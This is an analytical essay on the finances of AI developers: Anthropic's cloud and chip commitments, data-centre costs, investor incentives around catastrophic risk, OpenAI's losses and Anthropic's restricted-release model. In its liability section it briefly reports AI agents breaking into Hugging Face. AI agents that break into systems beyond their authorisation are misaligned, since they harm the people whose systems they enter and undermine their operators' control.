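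Under a non-cancellable commitment, a developer faces future bills that are the same size whether it releases a model now or delays it, and it has to find the cash to pay them. A delay doesn't change what Anthropic owes Amazon next year, but it could affect whether Anthropic is able to pay. This pressure to release returns with each bill until the contract ends.

An option is a right to buy something later, without an obligation to do so. Fluidstack, which supplies data-centre space to Anthropic, has a ten-year lease at the Lake Mariner site, with two options to extend it by five years each. If demand is weak, it can choose not to extend. An option may cost money to obtain, but it reduces pressure afterwards because its holder can wait for more information. A contract that the customer can cancel at short notice has much the same effect.

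### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic's contracts with the three big cloud companies are mostly non-cancellable. It must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. If it spends less, it has to pay Amazon the difference, according to Mint's *Explained*. It can leave the contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

The Google contract has similar terms, with a minimum of $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. Microsoft's minimum is $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the three minimums at $276.2 billion in total and reports that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. If a data centre is late, Anthropic therefore gets the computing later and pays for it later.

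Anthropic has also agreed to pay about $161.2 billion in rent to lease equipment through Broadcom, which supplies Google-designed chips called TPUs. Neither side can cancel the leases unless the other defaults. Together, the leases and the three cloud contracts bring Anthropic's clearly non-cancellable commitments to at least $437 billion.

Anthropic's deals with SpaceX, which owns xAI, commit it for a much shorter time. Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once the full capacity is available, which SpaceX expects in December 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. By comparison, the minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft total about $2.9 billion a month when spread evenly over their terms. But after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel the SpaceX deals on 90 days' notice. From then on, Anthropic is committed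 to only about three months of payments, or roughly $9.3 billion. That makes these the obvious deals to cancel if Anthropic needs to cut costs, but SpaceX could also cancel them when Anthropic most needs the capacity.

Other agreements are conditional. Anthropic expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on further TPU capacity, but the amount depends on how much capacity the suppliers make available and on other conditions. When Broadcom announced an earlier agreement for about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, it said that Anthropic's use of the capacity depended on its "continued commercial success", according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Either side can withdraw from $34.9 billion of Anthropic's agreement with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time.

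Anthropic accepts long commitments partly because capacity bought at short notice costs more. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, at prices it described as significantly higher than those in its multi-year contracts. It gave this as one of two main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The other was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for its donation-matching programme.

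When the money is due matters more than the total. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of commitments. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the first year's payments even without the money from its November share sale.

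After that, the remaining $381 billion due by the end of 2030 averages about $117 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. Anthropic will have to keep increasing its revenue unless it finds new funding or cancels the commitments it can. Payments then fall to an average of about $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045 because many of the present contracts will have ended, though Anthropic will presumably have signed others by then.

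Amodei's remark about planning for low growth predates most of these contracts. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion at the end of September 2026. Revenue also grew greatly in that period, so the company may have stayed as cautious as he described, but outsiders can't check this without seeing its low-growth forecast.

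### Why the published totals differ

Press reports put Anthropic's commitments at from $417 billion to more than $900 billion. The totals come from different versions of the prospectus and include different kinds of deals.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Fortune | Agreements with several suppliers, without the reserved TPU capacity |
| About $450 billion | Wall Street Journal | Cloud agreements over 7 to 10 years, most of them non-cancellable |
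| $518 billion | Reuters, 29 September | Six partners, including deals that Anthropic can cancel |
| $782 billion to $807 billion | Tom's Hardware, from the 26 October filing | Nine named deals, including conditional ones |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's amendment of 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases with a fixed sum |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's amendment of 10 November | The same, updated |

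The contracts listed in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report based on a confidential draft, add up to the $518 billion. The draft listed $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and $20 billion for the chip company AMD. Without xAI and AMD, the sum is $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total, the same share that Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

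About $53 billion of the gap between $518 billion and the October figure came from larger deals with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The rest came from Tom's Hardware also counting $86 billion for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, and the $125 billion to $150 billion of reserved TPU capacity. MarketWatch also reached a total of up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating that total as fixed debt, because it mixes firm commitments with possible spending.

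Anthropic's own total is higher still, even though it leaves out the reserved TPU capacity and the AMD deal, neither of which has a fixed sum. So it must include more than $250 billion that Tom's Hardware did not count. Long leases on buildings may explain part of this. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a twenty-year lease in Kentucky for capacity that will arrive during 2027 and 2028. Such leases would also explain why the payments run until 2045, long after today's chips are obsolete.

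The lower totals are harder to reconstruct. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays the Fortune report, dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025. Minimum purchases at that date were $55 billion, so the $417 billion probably includes agreements that Anthropic signed later. The Wall Street Journal's $450 billion, which the blog thezvi quotes, covers cloud agreements and seems to leave out Broadcom's equipment leases.

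For premise 2, the $437 billion that Anthropic owes to three cloud companies and Broadcom is a better guide than any of the larger totals. It understates the firm commitments because it leaves out the Nscale contract, which is also hard to cancel, but Anthropic would have to pay almost all of it if its suppliers deliver.

OpenAI's plans are similar in size, but outsiders know less about its contracts. Its $665 billion spending forecast through 2030 may include computing it hasn't yet agreed to buy. Anthropic's $451.6 billion covers roughly the same years but includes only signed agreements. The $500 billion often quoted for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, isn't comparable with either figure, because OpenAI expects to share that cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX.

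### What a gigawatt costs in a year

To see what a delay costs, it helps to turn the price of a data centre into a yearly sum. On top of the $38 billion that a typical one-gigawatt site costs up front, Epoch AI puts its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. The up-front money also has a cost over time, because lenders charge interest and shareholders could have invested elsewhere. The usual method spreads it over the life of the site in equal payments, as with a mortgage:

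yearly cost = up-front cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) + running cost

Here r is the yearly rate of return that funders require, and n is the number of years. At 10% over five years, each dollar spent up front costs 26.4 cents a year. The $38 billion therefore costs $10.0 billion a year. Running costs bring the total to about $10.9 billion a year, or $0.9 billion a month.

Five years is too short a lifetime for the buildings and their electrical equipment, which can serve several generations of chips. Epoch AI's data-centre hub, which measures a gigawatt slightly differently, puts 68% of the up-front cost in computer hardware. With that split, the hardware here costs about $25.9 billion and everything else about $12.1 billion. If the hardware lasts five years and everything else lasts twenty, the yearly cost falls to about $9.2 billion.

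The assumed lifespan of the chips makes a larger difference. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* uses only three years, on the grounds that data-centre chips often last no longer. A three-year lifespan would raise the yearly cost to $12.7 billion. Epoch AI bases its server lifespans partly on those large cloud companies use in their accounts. These companies have an incentive to assume long lifespans, because spreading the cost over more years raises the profit they report today.

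Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the end of a chip's life. A working chip can be a poor use of electricity once a much better one exists. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used, a chip is worth about 37% of its original price after three years and 19% after five. A buyer who wants the newest hardware for training may replace it by then, while someone serving an older model might keep it longer.

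Rental contracts are some evidence for the longer estimates. Broadcom's leases to Anthropic run for five years, and lenders have lent against such payments. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Some of that capacity is at Colossus, which xAI first filled with chips in 2024. However, this evidence is weakened because Broadcom has guaranteed much of the debt behind its leases, and Anthropic can cancel the SpaceX deal long before the chips are five years old.

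### Whether a pause leaves the chips idle

A company that switched off a gigawatt site for three months would lose about $2.7 billion of capacity and save very little, because running costs are only about 8% of the yearly total. This suggests that a developer with large commitments can't afford to leave its chips idle. It could still pause training and use the chips to serve customers or rent them to someone else.

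Developers already move chips between these uses. Anthropic treats its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. Brown, an Anthropic executive quoted by Techopedia, said the company was about to run Claude for customers on Colossus, which xAI had built to train its own models. SpaceX said in its share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training its next model at Colossus II while renting out capacity there.

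The objection is a good one for Anthropic in 2026. In the first half of the year, stopping all training, research and internal use and leaving the chips idle would have wasted about $1 billion a month. But Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so it could have used many of those chips for customers. In the third quarter, it might also have avoided some of the $5.0 billion it spent on expensive short-term computing. In the first half, each dollar of computing used to serve paying customers brought in almost $7 of revenue. Additional customers may bring in less per dollar than the average, but a short pause in training could still have raised Anthropic's profits.

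How well a developer could absorb a pause in development by switching its computing to customers depends on how much unmet demand there is. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026, so switching all of it to them would have given them at least 3.7 times as much capacity. Anthropic might have had to cut its prices sharply to sell it all. New capacity also keeps arriving under existing contracts, so a long pause would be harder to absorb than a short one.

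If a developer pauses for a long time while rivals keep training, its customers will eventually move to better models, so it will also lose revenue while it has spare chips. If all the leading developers paused together, none would lose customers to a newer model, but they would all have spare chips and the price of renting chips would probably fall.

How easily a company can rent out its chips also depends on the type of chip. Andrew Giudici of the credit-rating agency KBRA considers Google's TPUs harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies use them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. TPUs make up a large part of Anthropic's commitments. A company that rents its computing would also need its supplier's permission to rent it to someone else.

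The objection fails completely when the danger comes from the model already on sale. If a developer finds that its agents are unsafe to run, using more chips to run them makes the problem worse. The developer would have to stop serving customers too, unless it could return to an older model they would still pay for. It would then lose revenue while still owing minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

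## What returns funders expect

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay for more computing than their present revenue could cover, so their funders must believe the companies will earn far more later. Funders can express that belief as an expected return, which is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, compared with the sum invested.

### A small chance of a vast payoff

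In an invented example, investors put $100 billion into a developer. There is a 10% chance that their stake will be worth $3 trillion in five years, and otherwise they get nothing. The expected payoff is 10% of $3 trillion, or $300 billion. That is triple the investment, a return of about 25% a year, so on average this is an excellent investment even though the investors have a 90% chance of losing everything.

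Suppose the investors could earn 10% a year elsewhere. Their $100 billion would grow to $161 billion in five years, so the developer needs a 5.4% chance of success to match that. If its chance is 10%, they could invest up to $186 billion and still expect to do as well as elsewhere.

The result depends heavily on the probability of success, which nobody can measure. If it is 3%, the expected payoff is $90 billion and the investors lose money on average. Investors also have to be able to survive the likely loss, so a bet like this can suit a pension fund investing 1% of its money but not a family investing its savings. Spreading money over many such bets makes the overall result steadier, but less so if they are all bets on AI, because they could fail together.

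The example leaves out middling outcomes, in which a developer disappoints its investors but is still worth something. These outcomes matter for companies that already have billions of dollars in revenue.

### Harm that investors don't bear

Suppose success brings a 5% chance of a disaster that does $50 trillion of harm to other people and wipes out the payoff. The investors get paid in 9.5% of cases instead of 10%, so their expected payoff falls to $285 billion, still a return of about 23% a year. The disaster happens in 0.5% of cases, so the expected harm to others is $250 billion.

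Subtracting the harm from the payoff leaves $35 billion, less than the $100 billion invested. The bet is good for the investors but a loss overall, unless users benefit by at least $65 billion on average. That means about $680 billion in the cases where the developer succeeds without a disaster, which is plausible for a product that earns its owners $3 trillion. Whether society should want the bet therefore depends on the harm and the benefit to users, and the investors have no reason to count either.

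On the same numbers, removing the risk of disaster would add $15 billion to the investors' expected payoff and spare everyone else $250 billion. The investors would therefore refuse a safety measure that removed the risk but cost them $20 billion. They would also refuse a delay that removed the risk but cut the chance of success from 10% to 9%, because their expected payoff would fall to $270 billion.

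Unlike Miller's argument about reckless investors, this argument doesn't depend on a catastrophe that destroys the value of money. But his extreme case still applies to Anthropic's shares and bonds, which the blog thezvi points out would "perform identically" if AI killed everyone. Investors therefore can't protect themselves from that outcome by choosing one over the other, and the prices of the two can't be used to infer how likely investors think it is.

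Defenders of the market can reply that funders bear more of the harm than the example allows, because large funds own shares in most big companies and a $50 trillion disaster would hit nearly all of them. If the developer's investors owned 10% of everything the disaster destroyed, their expected loss would rise by $25 billion, but the bet would still pay them well. They would do better to earn 10% a year elsewhere only if they owned at least about half of what was destroyed. Each investor can also argue, as Miller's did, that somebody else would have put in the money anyway.

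Liability law can make a developer pay for the harm it causes. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But courts can't take more than a company has, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. In the example, the disaster has already wiped out the investors' payoff, so a lawsuit would cost them nothing more. Liability works best for harms that a company can pay for and survive, such as a hacking incident.

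An insurer charges its premium before anything goes wrong, so the developer pays even if the disaster would bankrupt it. But insurers can only promise what they could pay. At a 0.5% risk of disaster, a fair premium on a $100 billion policy is $500 million, too little to change the investors' decision. Covering the full $50 trillion in damage would cost $250 billion and stop the project, but no insurer could pay that claim. Insurers might have more influence through the safety conditions they attach to smaller policies.

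### What each kind of funder wants

The 10% bet would suit a shareholder but not a lender. If the developer borrows a dollar for five years at 8.5%, it owes about $1.50 at the end. The lender gets that in one case out of ten and nothing in the others, which is 15 cents on average. A shareholder who puts in the same dollar gets $3 on average. Because a lender is owed the same amount however valuable the borrower becomes, it wants a borrower that is almost certain to survive.

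Investors charged Anthropic 8.5% interest on the riskiest $4.5 billion of the debt that paid for its Google-designed chips. They accepted 5.75% on another $24 billion, according to Epoch AI, partly because those lenders get repaid first and Broadcom has promised to cover losses if Anthropic stops paying. Anthropic's own bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, thezvi reports.

| Type of claim | What it rewards | Example |
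|---|---|---|
| Shares | Growth in the company's value | Anthropic's public shareholders |
| Convertible notes | Growth, with a right to repayment as a fallback | Amazon's $8.0 billion of notes in Anthropic, bought from 2023 to 2025 |
| Bonds and loans | Steady cash flow until the debt is repaid | The $34.5 billion borrowed to buy chips for Anthropic |
| Supplier credit | Sales of chips to a customer that keeps paying | Broadcom's guarantee of up to $29 billion |
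| Cloud companies' stakes | Growth, plus sales of computing capacity | Microsoft's stake in OpenAI |

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. The holder can wait to see how the company does, and usually converts the note if the company has done well. Amazon's notes in Anthropic were converting into non-voting shares in 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon has also offered Anthropic a line of credit that grows as Amazon delivers computing capacity, so Amazon's lending and sales increase together.

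Cloud companies can profit from a developer even if its shares do badly, as long as it buys enough computing. Microsoft received about half of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025. Such a supplier wants the developer to train and run models as much as possible. Lenders care less about growth than about whether the developer has the cash to make its payments on time. A long pause hurts both cloud companies and lenders, while a shareholder who doesn't need to sell can wait for the company's value to recover.

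### Suppliers that invest in their own customers

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a company that uses the money to buy the supplier's products. In another invented example, a chip company buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, which spends the whole sum on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip company reports $10 billion of sales, and its net cost for the shares is only $3 billion. The shares will have been a bargain if the developer thrives, but if it fails, the chip company loses its $3 billion and the future sales that its own shareholders were counting on.

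The money often passes through several companies. The Week's *The AI bubble* explains that Nvidia invests in OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing from cloud companies, which in turn buy chips from Nvidia. It also cites a Bank for International Settlements estimate that AI companies themselves supplied over half of the investment the industry received from 2021 to 2025.

Deals in which a supplier funds its customer can be sound. The supplier may know the customer's business better than a bank does, and the customer may have plenty of buyers of its own. But outsiders can't tell how much demand would exist without the supplier's money, and several kinds of loss would arrive together. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the International Monetary Fund warns of a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than investors expect, with falling share prices, debts that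 are harder to repay and promised revenue that never comes.

When Anthropic listed its shares, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and others agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in a separate sale at the same price, according to Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss* (2026). Anthropic buys computing from all four named companies. The $26 billion would cover only about four months of the $70.7 billion Anthropic has to pay in the year to September 2027.

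How much of Anthropic's revenue is circular is less clear. The Week reports that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Microsoft account for almost half of the company's revenue. However, customers outside Anthropic's five largest accounts brought in about 79% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Indian Express (2026). The figures probably differ because the cloud companies resell Claude to many businesses, which Anthropic counts as separate customers. If so, most of this revenue is not circular. Some of it still depends on investors, since a significant portion of Anthropic's customers are, according to the company, AI start-ups living on venture funding.

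### Anthropic's accounts and its listing

Anthropic roughly broke even in 2026 on its operating result, which compares revenue with the cost of running the business. But its net loss, which includes changes in the value of what it owes investors, reached $104 billion in nine months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the results for the latest quarter.

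| Anthropic in 2026 | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Charge for revalued notes and similar items | $72.4 billion | about $22 billion | $94 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion | $104 billion |

The charge arises because holders of convertible notes have a right to shares. When Anthropic's estimated value rises, the notes become worth more, and under accounting rules Anthropic must record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Its investors record gains, and Amazon reported one of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mostly on its Anthropic shares. The charges should largely stop once the notes become shares after the listing, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German analysis of the filing.

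Anthropic had also spent very little of its funders' money. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, and its operations had brought in $3.9 billion of cash in six months. For these reasons, thezvi considers the company profitable. That is a fair description of the first half of 2026, but most of the payments Anthropic has promised its suppliers come later.

Anthropic's revenue could also fall quickly. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from customers who pay according to how much they use Claude, and many of them can use it less. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It expects that share to shrink as enforcement improves.

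On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers paid $81.3 billion for 980 million shares. About $79.4 billion of that goes to Anthropic, before fees, and $2.0 billion to its founders, who sold some of their own shares. Including the $26 billion of separate purchases, the total was $107.3 billion. The previous record was SpaceX's $75 billion in June.

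Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the $83 offer price, while the Nasdaq fell 2.2%. Investors had asked for seven times as many shares as were on sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic shares slip 5% after record $107.3 billion IPO*. The price later dipped below $83, then rose in December to 45% above the offer price.

The closing price valued Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares it has promised but not yet issued, according to The Paypers (2026). Prospective buyers had discussed valuations of up to $2 trillion in early October, and some had discussed valuations as low as $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. Valuations that can change this much in five weeks are a poor guide to what a company will earn over ten years.

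The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting the promised shares. For buyers at that price to earn 10% a year, the company has to be worth about $2.5 trillion in five years. If investors then valued it at five times its annual revenue, it would need revenue of about $500 billion a year, more than seven times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

### OpenAI's losses and its disputed run rate

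OpenAI is private, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks. The leaked accounts for 2025 show an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron (2026), who obtained the accounts, puts the final loss at around $38.5 billion. But Cape Fear Advisors cites a net loss of $60.4 billion from the same accounts. Both totals include large charges outside normal operations, so the operating loss is the better guide to what the business costs to run.

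In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% to $10 billion and its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter, while Anthropic lost about 3 cents. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion at the end of the quarter, enough to cover about three years of operating losses at that rate.

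OpenAI has had to ask new investors for less than it first wanted. In October it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*). In November it reportedly raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It later reduced its target to around $20 billion (Gupta, *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*). Even the $1.25 trillion valuation is well above the $852 billion valuation at which it had last raised money.

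Reports of OpenAI's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, differ by as much as $20 billion. OpenAI gave a figure of about $50 billion in October, and Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that it had given investors a figure of $70 billion a month earlier. onvista's *OpenAI* (2026) partly attributes the difference to OpenAI counting sales on its own platform but not those through other companies' platforms. The latest figure comes from a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

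| Date or basis | OpenAI's run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Figure given to investors in September | about $70 billion | Landymore |
| 1 October | nearly $70 billion | Dina |
| October | $50 billion, with $70 billion forecast for the end of 2026 | The Paypers, citing Reuters |
| End of November | $50 billion, unchanged in two months | Hindustan Times |
| With sales through other platforms | $61 billion to $63 billion | onvista |

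Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $40 billion. A run rate based on the last month of a growing quarter should be higher, so $50 billion is believable, but $70 billion is not unless it was a forecast or included other sales. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said the November figure was nearly 20% below OpenAI's own target. Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes that the agency couldn't verify this.

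Run rates can mislead even when nobody disputes them. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's advertising business had reached $3 billion in annualised revenue. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, explained that this was the sales from one of the busiest shopping days of the year, multiplied up to a full year.

### The cloud companies' own cash

Cloud companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits from other businesses, which made them patient funders. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. A company that spends more than its operations bring in has to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace.

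Recent borrowing fits the projection, though it doesn't prove it came true on time. The Week reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have borrowed about $214 billion in 2026, up from $83 billion in 2025. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which mainly rent out computing for AI, are in a weaker position, with about $100 billion of debt, nine times their annual revenue.

Borrowing also became more expensive. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, and yields on long-term government bonds reached levels last seen in 2002, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). Higher rates make distant payoffs worth less today. In the first invented example, the expected $300 billion justifies a stake of $186 billion if investors require 10% a year, but only $149 billion if they require 15%.

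### Whether the returns will come

People who think AI is a bubble can accept that it is useful, since railways were useful and many people who funded them still lost money. Their strongest argument is the gap between spending and revenue. The Week cites a projection of $10 trillion in AI infrastructure spending between 2025 and 2032, and estimates that AI firms would need $3.5 trillion of annual revenue by 2032 to justify it. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate, and $3.5 trillion is about 32 times that. Other firms will earn part of the $3.5 trillion, but if AI revenue as a whole has to grow 32-fold, it must rise by almost 80% a year for six years.

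Falling prices make that harder. Morningstar, an investment research firm, found that the price of having AI process text had dropped 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents, according to Yeni Şafak. At the lower price, customers have to use 34 times as much to spend the same amount. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. The pessimists also doubt that customers gain enough to keep paying. The Bank of England estimates that companies adopting AI have become only 0.5% more productive over three years.

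Optimists answer that usage has so far grown faster than prices have fallen. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, and its run rate reached about $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan argues that even a 90% price cut wouldn't reduce total spending if usage kept growing at its current pace. The share of US businesses using AI rose from 13% to 25% in the year to October 2026. An analyst quoted by Investing News Network says customers are using the capacity companies build, unlike in the internet boom around 2000.

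Data from Vercel, a platform for software developers, offer some support to both sides. Free-to-download models handled more than half of its AI text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, which suggests that many customers will switch to cheaper models. But Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on AI there, so customers seem willing to pay much more for some kinds of work.

Forecasts for AI companies differ widely. NDTV Profit's column *The AI Trade is Done* (2026) predicts that circular deals will unwind in 2027, share prices will fall further and many smaller AI companies will disappear. The survivors would resemble electricity companies, and most of the profit would go to businesses that use AI. New Street Research, whose forecasts appear in *Anthropic Aktie*, expects Anthropic's revenue to rise from about $53 billion in 2026 to $505 billion in 2030. The investment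 bank William Blair calls Anthropic's shares relatively cheap, at seven to eight times the revenue it expects in 2027, compared with eleven times for similar companies.

New Street's forecast implies growth of about 76% a year. If that rate held steady, Anthropic would need about $93 billion of revenue in 2027, which its October run rate makes quite likely. Adding more than $200 billion of yearly revenue between 2029 and 2030 would be harder, so results from the next year or so will do little to settle whether the forecast is right. Khan says it is unclear how fast businesses will adopt AI. He notes that radios went from about 10% to 90% of American homes within a decade, while washing machines took several. Slow adoption could ruin a company whose bills are due by 2030, even if the market eventually becomes as large as the optimists expect.

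OpenAI's position is more fragile. It has about $750 billion of computing commitments up to 2030, and onvista argues that it has a good chance of meeting them. Onvista assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion in 2027 and then grows by 40% a year, which gives $746 billion over the four years. It acknowledges that the outcome depends on how much of that revenue is left as cash after other costs. The total also depends heavily on growth in 2027. If revenue only doubles that year, the four-year total is about $497 billion, and OpenAI would be more than $120 billion short even after adding the $130 billion it already holds.

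The evidence for Anthropic's revenue is better than the evidence that OpenAI can pay its bills, and the smaller cloud companies look most exposed. A crash would put the most pressure on developers with large fixed payments, because a developer that struggles to raise new money has to earn it from customers sooner. After missing its revenue target, OpenAI already plans to show advertisements to more ChatGPT users, although Altman once called advertising a last resort, and to launch new models for markets such as cybersecurity.

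## Whether those returns require wide commercial release

Premise 3 is that funders need returns that only wide commercial use can give. The argument for it depends largely on how quickly a model loses its advantage over rivals.

### Why developers release early and to many customers

Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's draft prospectus says that new models drive usage and revenue, and that the company needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive.

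Rivals catch up quickly. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months. Prices are also falling. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, and the Chinese developer Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5.

A hypothetical example shows how a short lead and fixed bills can make it expensive to delay a release. Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a month from a model that is ahead of its rivals and $1 billion a month from one they have matched. Its rivals will match its new model six months from now, regardless of when it is released, and its bills are $2 billion a month. If the developer releases the model today, it earns $24 billion over the next year, enough to pay its bills. If it spends two more months on testing, it earns $20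 billion and falls $4 billion short.

The example assumes that the rivals' timetable is fixed, but a release helps rivals, who can study the new model or train on its answers. A developer that kept its model private might stay ahead for longer, but it would earn nothing from selling it.

Fixed costs also give Anthropic a reason to seek many customers, because it owes its suppliers the same minimum however many people use Claude. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million, according to The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Individual users matter partly because they persuade their employers to buy. The New Republic reports that Anthropic calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine". Rivals also move quickly to attract customers whom a developer turns away. When Anthropic limited usage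 at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

The 80% figure exaggerates how fast revenue would disappear without new releases. Customers tend to move to the newest model, so a company that releases every few months will earn most of its money from new models even if the old ones would have kept selling. The third quarter of 2026 is a better test, because Anthropic's models had become less competitive. Its revenue still rose 45% that quarter, down from 145% in the quarter before. The blog thezvi links the slower growth to unpopular versions of Opus and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

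Customer relationships seem to last longer than any one model. PitchBook argues that businesses have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into the systems they use to test and ship software that they would keep it through a change of model. Customers who were already paying Anthropic in 2025 were spending about nine times as much a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*.

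Anthropic could also cover its computing commitments for about two years without any sales, using the $132 billion it held at the end of June and the roughly $105 billion from its November share sales. The pressure to release this month therefore comes more from the larger bills due from late 2027 and the risk of permanently losing customers than from a shortage of cash.

### Selling to a few vetted customers

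Claude Mythos Preview is the main test of whether a developer can support itself on restricted sales. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Anthropic at first thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release. In April 2026, the company gave access to about 50 organisations that could use the model to protect important software. In June it announced about 150 more, which had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

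Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, with separate prices for the text a customer sends and the text the model writes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the restricted model's price, and Quartz (2026) lists the price of Fable 5, the public version that followed. The November update cost 20% less, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Launches Powerful New Models Ahead of Wall Street Debut* (2026).

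| Release in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | About 50 vetted organisations, with about 150 more from June | $25 and $125 |
| June | Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards | $10 and $50 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | The public, with safeguards | 20% less than the previous version |

Press reports on Anthropic's finances give no separate revenue figure for Mythos. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes part of the company's growth to the model but doesn't give an amount. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free usage, so some of the early use brought in no money.

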